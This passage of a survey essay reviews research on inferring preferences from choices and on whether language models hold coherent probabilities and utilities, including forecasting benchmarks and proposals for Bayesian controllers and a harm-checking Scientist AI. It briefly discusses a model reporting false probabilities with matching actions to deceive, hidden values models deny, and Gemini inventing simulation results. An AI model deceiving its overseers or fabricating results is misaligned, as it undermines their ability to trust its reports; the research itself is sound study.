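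Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of their limited time and attention. This would rule out the woman who always does what she least wants, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. It would also give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. The assumption is sensible, but it may not settle whether the commuter underrates her health or just doesn't care about it very much.

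### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that some small errors in the model can lead to large errors in what a machine infers people want.

An error in β is harmless, because it multiplies all the inferred utilities by the same factor, and the unit of utility is arbitrary. But an error in the *discount rate*, which is how much less a benefit counts the later it comes, can be disastrous, however small the error. Suppose a woman can have either something worth 910 now, or something worth 1,000 next year plus a small extra now. She counts next year's benefits at 91%, so the two main benefits are equally good, and the extra, worth 1 to her, puts the later option ahead by 1. A machine that assumes she counts them at 92% calculates that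 the later option is ahead by 10 before including the extra. Her choices show that it is ahead by only 1 with the extra, so the machine infers that the extra is worth −9 and that she dislikes it.

Small errors about the consequences of actions can have equally bad effects. Skalse and Abate also showed that under the standard noisy models, people who want very different things can behave almost identically, so a machine that has seen only a sample of someone's behaviour could mistake what they want.

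These are worst cases. The example needed two large benefits that almost cancelled out, and most choices aren't so finely balanced. A machine could also avoid some of the trouble if it could correctly rule out certain wants in advance. The results show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee good inferences, but they don't show how often the inferences go badly wrong in practice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate add that the accuracy needed depends on how the machine will use the inferences. If it only has to copy a good driver, it can be wrong about what she wants as long as it drives well. It needs to be right if it will act on those wants in situations she never faced.

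### What language models expect of people

Language models have to predict what people will do without being given a formula for human choice. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's answers were closer to people's actual choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

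Maximising the average payout is a stricter standard than maximising expected utility, so some of the people may have been cautious rather than irrational. But caution doesn't explain why the predictions failed, since they were supposed to allow for it.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They asked models to rank 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the models matched how people *expect* one another to behave. This makes the error hard to notice, because someone checking a model's account of human behaviour will probably find it convincing.

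Later studies disagree about how general the problem is. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best answer is about 33. If they all choose 33, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0. In a 1995 experiment, no human player chose 0 and only 6% went below 10. Most of the 2024 models chose lower numbers than people do because they treated their opponents as more sophisticated, and HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that they often lost as a result. The published version of the study included some newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates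 human rationality, study finds*.

However, Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, found that models could predict some biases. They gave 1,648 people six decisions through a chatbot to test whether people were swayed by wording or stuck with an existing arrangement. Models given each person's conversation and background reproduced both biases, although their accuracy varied between problems. GPT-4 models did better than GPT-5. A second study with 1,100 people, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), had similar results. These decisions came from famous experiments that were probably described in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues' gambles, with thousands of different combinations of prizes and probabilities, were a harder test of whether a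 model can predict how people choose.

Some researchers also have models make choices in place of human subjects. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and no leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that 12 newer models, like people, were more likely to pick an expensive product when the purchase was described as a treat. Their theory is that the description leads people to give less weight to price and more to quality, but both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations they tested with models. A shop that used such models to set its prices could therefore be misled even if the models' choices seemed human.

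### Should machines aim at preferences at all?

Better models of human error would still assume that people have settled preferences behind their errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. As the experiments on prices and choices suggested, people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and sometimes they have none. The woman with job offers in Leeds and Hull might choose each half the time if someone kept asking. The formula would then give the jobs equal utilities and imply that a small pay rise in one offer should make her prefer it, but the rise doesn't have that effect.

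Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility leaves out a person's reasons. Someone might choose an answer because it is honest or because it is flattering, and a machine that has only her choice to go on can't tell what she would want in a new situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same criticism of training on comparisons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them. After six months of taxis, the commuter may no longer want to walk, which would make the machine's initially mistaken belief about her true.

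Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, agreed on by the people it affects. A good human assistant who noticed that the commuter kept taking the bus wouldn't conclude that she didn't care about her health. He might ask whether she still wanted to walk more. In effect, the role supplies some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour could not. But people disagree about what a good assistant would do, and somebody has to settle this.

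A defender of the preference model can accept much of this criticism and still use the model. Armstrong and Mindermann call inferring preferences from choices "an often acceptable approximation", though they warn that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that utilities are useful because they are compact. A list of everything a person has preferred would be enormous and give little guidance about a new choice, while a few numbers can be applied to that choice directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learning rewards from people for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

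Role-based standards may not replace the formula either. To teach a model what a helpful answer is, a company would probably still ask people which of two answers was more helpful, then fit scores to their replies. The scores would measure how well an answer met the standard instead of how much people liked it, but a systematic bias in the judges, such as mistaking a confident answer for a correct one, would distort them in the same way.

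## Do language models hold beliefs and preferences that can be written as numbers?

A language model will give a probability for almost any claim and choose between almost any two outcomes. That doesn't show that it has credences or utilities, since a program that printed random percentages would also give probabilities. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model's probabilities agree with one another, change correctly when evidence comes in, match what actually happens, and fit the model's choices. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested, so older results may not hold for current models.

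Language models produce two kinds of probability. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece and then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. If someone asks it whether it will rain tomorrow, it might have a 0.7 chance of writing "yes". If someone asks for the chance of rain, it might write "70%". The 0.7 is the probability of the model giving a particular answer, while the 70% is a statement about the weather, and the two needn't agree. Most of the studies below use written probabilities.

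### Do the probabilities agree with one another?

Early models' probability judgments were inconsistent in much the same way as people's. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA 2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into the sums that Costello and Watts had used to test people. As with people, the errors were larger in sums where noise should remain than where it should cancel. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

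Zhu and Griffiths suspect that training a model to predict the next word makes it behave like the Bayesian sampler, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. But their results fit the miscounting theory equally well. A model that answered 50% to everything would also produce this pattern of sums, but its answers would never vary, whereas these models' answers varied between attempts.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did much better. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it the 78 questions from the 2020 election study 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of a different participant. GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 19% of possible cases, against 59% for the people, and it almost never rated a combination above *both* of its parts.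 The sum of its probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with 25 points for the people. GPT-5's training data must have included the election result, but on average it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't simply repeating the result.

GPT-5 had some help. Each new question came with the model's seven previous answers, and the six questions about single states came first. So whenever it had to answer about one candidate, any earlier answer about the other was still in view. (People, too, answered those questions close together.)

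Runs with more conjunction fallacies also had more disjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that a single mechanism causes both errors, but arithmetic might be enough to explain it. Suppose a model gives A 30%, B 60% and "A and B" 35%, which is five points more than A. If its answers obey the addition law, it must give "A or B" 55% (30 + 60 − 35), which is five points less than B. A model that obeys the addition law will therefore commit the two fallacies together and to the same extent, whatever causes them.

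### Separate conversations

Models give much less consistent probabilities when they can't see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities given by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Qwen 2.5 32B (2024). They wrote 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, ten tested whether a claim always got at least as high a probability as a stronger claim that implied it, and ten tested whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer.

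When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and check produced contradictions in more than half of the sets. The table shows some of Gemini's answers.

| One question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
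| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures before 2027? | 10% |

When all the questions in a set came up in one conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of the sets and Gemma in only one of the 30. So these models can apply the rules of probability to numbers already in the conversation. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models lack a lasting representation of the world that every conversation draws on.

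The rates for separate conversations look worse than they are, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a failure, even 30% for one wording and 31% for the other. One pair of questions also didn't mean quite the same thing, since a court can *block* a rule temporarily without *striking it down*. But small differences like these can't explain the answers in the table.

Filbry and colleagues mention an argument by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) that language models can never be ideally rational, because the probabilities they state are samples of text. Suppose a model answers "60%" or "70%" equally often when asked for the probability of rain, and "40%" or "30%" equally often when asked for the probability of no rain. Its average answers, 65% and 35%, are coherent. But if the two questions come up in separate conversations, the answers will add up to 100% only half the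 time, and a bookmaker could profit when they don't. Making the model always give its most likely answer would remove the variation, but those answers might still conflict.

This is a good reason to doubt that separate samples will ever be perfectly coherent. The reason is weaker within a conversation, where a later answer can depend on an earlier one. It also applies to people if, as in the Bayesian sampler model, they imagine new cases for each question. Failing Goldstein's standard therefore doesn't show that a language model has no credences, unless people have none either.

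### Does evidence change them by the right amount?

Filbry and colleagues tested belief updating with two games. In one, twenty questions, a model tries to identify an animal and gives each remaining candidate a probability. There is no external standard for what those probabilities should be, so the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the model's own judgements of how likely each answer would be for each animal, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave.

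In the other game, the model had to identify a protein from up to six experiments. The researchers invented the proteins so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data, and supplied every starting probability and formula, so the right answer could be calculated. One example had four equally likely proteins and one measurement. The measurement practically ruled out two proteins and was 29 times as probable for one of the remaining two as for the other, so the correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered immediately, and exactly the right answer when it could write out its working first. In Edwards's poker chip experiment, the odds were nearly the same, and most people answered between 70% and 80%.

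Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Gemma 4, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.6 played both games without writing out their reasoning. Their probabilities became badly wrong after a few experiments. By the end, each model's probability for the true answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. Part of this gap arose because models with the wrong probabilities also chose less informative experiments.

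The two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 could also write out their working. When they did, their answers in the protein game were almost exactly right, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent. They were slow, often rechecking a correct answer at length. They also improved a lot at twenty questions, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

A harder version of the protein game has no exact formula for the answer, so a player has to approximate it by simulation. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro answered after two experiments.

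| Protein | Correct | Written working only | Instructed not to simulate | Able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When Gemini could only work in writing, it identified simulation as the right method but couldn't run one, so it described a simulation and made up the results. When the researchers instructed it not to simulate, it took shortcuts and gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

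These results show that recent models can update correctly when someone supplies the prior and the strength of the evidence. They are weaker evidence that the models have credences of their own, since a student can also solve a textbook probability problem without holding any beliefs about its subject. Twenty questions is a better test of whether models have their own credences, because the probabilities come from the model, and the results there were less impressive.

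### How do models compare with expert forecasters?

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model on ForecastBench, the institute's test of predictions about real events. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores too close to the superforecasters' to tell apart, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters.

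Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions depend more on access to data than on judgement, and that so many systems enter that one will eventually come out ahead by luck. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

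Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoid the problem of old human scores, because a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score | Statistically significant? |
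|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

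These scores measure the accuracy of whole systems, and accuracy depends on more than calibration. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result to improve its calibration, and limit how high or low a probability can go. The use of these adjustments suggests that models' own probabilities are not already well calibrated.

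### Do the probabilities fit the choices?

A model's reported probability may be accurate yet unrelated to its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If the reported probability includes everything the model is using to predict an outcome, its action should not help us predict that outcome any better once we know that probability.

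Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses 40 as ill, of whom 20 have the disease, and 60 as healthy, of whom 10 have it. The 30% is right for the group as a whole, but the disease is three times as common among the patients diagnosed as ill. The diagnoses must reflect something about the patients that the 30% leaves out. A model acting on the 30% alone might vary its diagnoses at random, but random diagnoses wouldn't be related to who has the disease.

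This test doesn't require knowing the model's utilities, such as the weight it gives a missed disease relative to a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues add a second requirement, that as the reported probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They prove that if a model meets both requirements, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent whose credences really are the reported probabilities.

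They applied the tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, and ran GPT-5 with both minimal and extensive reasoning. The cases came from real records of heart disease and diabetes, and from two Bayesian networks that an expert had built for children with a fever and children who wouldn't stop crying. For each case, the model gave a probability in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

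In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's action provided some information about the patient's condition that its reported probability did not, though the amounts were mostly small. Using the action as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. The improvement was statistically clear in only half of the combinations. Only Llama clearly failed the second requirement, and only on the fever cases.

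If a model's actions don't match its stated probabilities, that needn't mean it is hiding anything. If it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% but is more likely to diagnose disease at 33%, its diagnoses will carry information that the rounded figures leave out. The researchers who studied rounding in surveys had the same difficulty with people.

Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests doesn't rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated model, which could report a false probability and choose actions to match. Other researchers train small programs to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. This might expose a false report, but the training requires examples that people have labelled, so the result may partly reflect the labels rather than the model's beliefs.

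Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. The probability a model gives that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely it considers each possibility. The models' probabilities usually differed from this average by much more than those of an ordinary statistical program trained on the correct probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of action weren't necessarily more coherent. A model's stated probabilities can therefore be a fair guide to its choices even when those probabilities contradict one another.

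### Do models have utilities?

Researchers have looked for utilities by making models choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and had each model answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order of the outcomes in half the trials.

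They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Like the formula for noisy choice in the last section, theirs allows for randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ of *x* − μ of *y*) / √(σ² of *x* + σ² of *y*)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

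Utilities fitted to some of the choices made by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly predicted 92% of its other choices, compared with 50% for answers picked at random. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of cases. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent values in a meaningful sense, and warn that some of these values are disturbing. For example, the models' choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

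The method may make preferences look more complete than they are. Nielsen and Rigotti let people decline to rank two gambles, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline. Reversing the order of the outcomes stops a habit of answering "A" from favouring either one, but a model that answered "A" every time would appear exactly indifferent. The models also denied ranking some lives above others when asked directly. Their forced choices may reveal values that they have learned to deny, or forcing a choice may produce a ranking that doesn't otherwise exist, as it seems to in people.

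A ranking is also easier to keep consistent than amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £50 for a chair, it should estimate that she would pay £20 to swap the lamp for the chair. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. The estimates concerned another person's preferences, so they don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results, but they show that a model can give numerical values that don't fit one consistent scale.

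*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) poses the most direct challenge. It tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they had "preferred" in pairwise choices, and none reliably did. Other cues did affect the quality of the work, so the experiment could detect a difference. One might object that a model has no reason to expect anyone to deliver the promised outcome, though the paper reports further experiments that count against other explanations of its result.

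Mazeika and colleagues had found some connection between fitted utilities and behaviour. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The two findings are compatible, because naming a painting is a choice between outcomes, whereas working harder for a reward is not. A person who prefers £5,000 to a coffee mug will usually do more to get the money. Language models do not seem to work harder for the outcomes they prefer, so fitted utilities may serve as an as-if model of their choices without measuring anything they are trying to get.

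*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests that alarming preferences in a language model are not necessarily a safety concern. This offers some reassurance that models won't act on their own initiative to bring about the outcomes they prefer. It is less reassuring when a model's job is to choose between options, such as which of two patients to treat first, because the utilities predict choices of that kind best.

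## Should artificial agents be built to quantify their beliefs explicitly?

In the last section, researchers fitted utilities to a language model's choices. An engineer could instead build an agent that stores a probability for each relevant claim and a utility for each outcome, then uses them to calculate what to do. AI researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether to build agents this way, and at first they mostly argued about where the probabilities would come from.

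### From rules to networks

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose a strategy by proving, in a formal language, that the strategy would achieve the program's goal. They rejected giving each statement a probability because people usually lack the information to work out the numbers. For example, a program planning a train journey would need probabilities for a strike, a broken-down engine, a lost ticket and many other events, and for every combination of them.

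In the 1970s, engineers built *expert systems*, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by following hundreds of rules. MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, gave each rule a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

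MYCIN combined factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, into 0.8. The formula was convenient because the total never went above 1 and the order of the evidence didn't matter. It can also be read as a form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a factor of *x* means that the evidence multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *x*). Then 0.6 multiplies them by 2.5, 0.5 multiplies them by 2, and 0.8 multiplies them by 5, which is 2.5 × 2. This multiplication is right only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the conclusion is true. On this reading, MYCIN's designers still needed a strong assumption about probabilities, even though they had avoided the word "probability".

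David Heckerman worked out a probabilistic interpretation of certainty factors for the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in 1985. According to *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Parsons, 2009), the founders of the conference felt that other AI researchers weren't giving probability fair consideration. Most of the field thought that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic problems.

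*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the many rival schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) objected that ordinary probability can't deal with a statement like "it is very likely that Mary is young", because "young" is vague. In Zadeh's *fuzzy logic*, a woman of 35 might be young to degree 0.6, which doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that she is young. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 1985) compared Bayesian theory with *belief functions*, which let a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time reports that a tree has fallen, the reasoner might assign 0.8 to the tree having fallen and 0 to it still standing. The other 0.2 supports neither, since an unreliable witness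 may happen to be right.

The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) challenged all of these methods in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that probability could do anything they could do, and do it better. Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, suggested that fuzzy methods filled a gap that existed only for people who thought of probabilities as frequencies. If probabilities are degrees of belief, a program can assign one to a claim about a single event. In these papers, Lindley and Cheeseman defended probability as a way to represent uncertainty, but they didn't explain how a programmer could find the probabilities.

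Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) went further towards answering McCarthy and Hayes by showing how to reason with Bayesian networks. A network needs far fewer numbers than a full list of combinations, as we saw in the seventh section, and those numbers are easier to supply. A doctor may know roughly how often pneumonia causes a cough but have no idea how common some combination of ten symptoms is.

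Networks also handle cases that simple rules get wrong. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake, and never otherwise. Each has a 1% chance of happening tonight, independently of the other. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 1% to about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The rule "if the alarm sounds, suspect a burglary" includes no way to reduce that suspicion when another cause is found.

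The most successful AI since about 2012 has nevertheless come from deep learning, which doesn't require anyone to draw such a network. An engineer training a neural network doesn't specify the relevant claims, how they depend on one another, or probabilities such as how often pneumonia causes a cough. The training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and few of those numbers mean anything on their own.

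### Beliefs outside the language model

Explicit probabilities may still be useful for deciding what to do with a language model's output. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes leaving language models as they are and putting beliefs and utilities in the *control layer*, the part of an AI system that chooses which models and tools to use, when to stop, and when to ask a person.

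There are two arguments against trying to make language models themselves quantify their beliefs explicitly. The first is that researchers have tried to make neural networks Bayesian since the early 1990s, often by replacing each network's single set of internal numbers with a probability distribution over all possible sets. This takes an enormous amount of computation for a large language model and has not led to major improvements in training. The second is that a model's probabilities for words are a poor guide to its confidence about the task. It may assign similar probabilities to "Yes" and "Certainly" as the first word when there is little doubt about the answer, or assign a probability near 1 to its next word when the outcome is very uncertain.

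The controller, by contrast, needs to track only a few things that matter to the decision, such as whether a piece of code works. It treats each message from a model or tool as evidence and learns from past tasks how much weight to give each source. It calls another tool only if the expected improvement in the outcome is greater than the cost.

Suppose an agent has written some code, and the controller's credence that it works is 80%. Releasing working code gains £100, releasing faulty code loses £300, and passing the code to a human programmer gains nothing. We can treat these sums as utilities. Releasing the code now is worth 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £300 = £20. A test is available that working code always passes and that catches three quarters of faulty code. If the agent runs it first and releases the code only if it passes, the expected gain is

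0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × 0.25 × £300 = £65.

The test is therefore worth £45. The table shows what happens if the agent can run more tests that are equally good and independent of one another.

| Tests passed so far | Credence that the code works | Value of releasing it now | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | £20 | £45 |
| 1 | 94.1% | £76 | £13 |
| 2 | 98.5% | £94 | £3 |

If each test costs £10, the agent should run two and then release the code, provided it passes both. If tests cost £20, one is enough.

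Papamarkou and colleagues accept that a controller can't work out the value of every possible sequence of tests, and suggest looking one step ahead as an approximation that takes less computation. That works in the table, but it can fail when no single test would change the decision. If releasing faulty code loses £3,000, for example, the agent should hand the code to a human unless it has passed two tests. An agent that looks only one step ahead will value the first test at zero and never run it. Planning for two tests is worth £42.50 and costs £18.50 on average, because the agent needs the second only if the code passes the first.

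The same method can handle questions with several possible answers. Papamarkou and colleagues give the example of a website failure that might be due to a memory leak, a fault in the timing of two processes, or a change in somebody else's software. Different agents inspect the logs, review recent changes and summarise what was happening when the site failed. The controller updates its probabilities for the three causes after each report, and calls an engineer if it remains too uncertain.

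A controller can also learn which agents are good at which tasks. Always choosing the agent with the best record would prevent it from finding out that a newer one is better. One solution is *Thompson sampling*, in which the controller randomly draws a success rate for each agent from its current credences, then uses the agent with the highest rate. An agent with only a few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so the controller sometimes chooses it. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the controller mostly chooses the best agent.

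This design has not been demonstrated to improve agents. Papamarkou and colleagues report no experiments and concede there is little evidence that agents perform worse without an explicit Bayesian controller. They expect the benefits to appear in long, high-stakes tasks that involve many tools.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed in 2025 to make the predictor itself Bayesian. Their *Scientist AI* would generate theories to explain its data and give each one a probability. It would answer questions by averaging over the theories, so its answers would reflect its uncertainty about which was right. It would have credences but no utilities, because it is meant to have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

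A Scientist AI could check the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

| | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Theory 2 | 25% | 1% |
| Theory 3 | 5% | 40% |

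The average chance of harm is about 2.3%, so a rule that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. Papamarkou and colleagues mention related work by Bengio and colleagues that bases the limit on cautious theories that are still plausible. If a theory with a probability of 5% counts as plausible, the relevant figure is 40%, and the rule blocks the action. This resembles the cautious rule for imprecise credences in the second section and has a similar drawback, because if the standard of plausibility is low enough, some plausible theory will predict disaster from almost any action.

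An AI without goals still depends on value judgements, because somebody has to decide what counts as serious harm and whether to set the limit at 5% or 0.5%. A Scientist AI would also have to consider a vast number of theories, so its developers want to train a neural network to approximate the right probabilities. But approximating doesn't make a hard problem easy unless the problem has some helpful structure, as Kwisthout and colleagues showed for theories of the human mind.

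### Agents that have to agree

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a more limited proposal in the comments on *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo's essay denying that the idea of an ideal Bayesian agent is much help in understanding real thinking. Clifton agreed with much of the essay but suggested building agents that could express their beliefs as probabilities and their preferences as utilities in certain situations, such as negotiations. Two AI systems in a dispute could then compare their numbers and calculate a fair bargain, instead of relying on training to have made them good at compromise.

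Ngo replied that people shouldn't spend time on explicit utilities just because an ideal Bayesian agent has them, unless they have other grounds for thinking it feasible. Clifton answered that the proposal didn't require agents to constantly calculate expected utilities over a huge range of possibilities, and wasn't obviously intractable.

Explicit probabilities and utilities could help agents find an alternative to conflict that they both prefer. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes two countries that both want a territory they can't divide, an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, a war would cost each of them 20, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. A lottery for the territory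 with the same odds would be worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second, so both would be better off.

But they have to agree on the odds. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to get 60 from a war. A lottery can't give both at least a 60% chance of the territory, so no lottery will satisfy them both. Clifton suggests they might agree on the odds by using a simulator they both trust.

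Center on Long-Term Risk's *Collaborative game specification* extends this idea from a single probability to a whole model of the situation, including what each outcome is worth to each side. It uses a version of *Chicken*, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both do very badly if neither does. Two agents have slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Each uses its own estimates to work out which of them should give way for the best total result. Each agent will conclude half the time that the other should give way, so a quarter of the time both will conclude this and crash.

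Under the proposal, the agents tell each other their estimates, average them, and do what the averaged model recommends. This gives each agent a reason to exaggerate. To discourage lying, an agent refuses to cooperate when the other's estimates are too far from its own. As a result, two honest agents whose estimates differ a lot will also fail to cooperate.

A shared model could also be wrong. If two nuclear powers agree on a model that underestimates the risk of false alarms, both may put their missiles on hair-trigger alert. Agents with the same model can also fight if one is hiding its strength or can't be trusted to keep a promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that such agents may have committed to different ideas of a fair deal.

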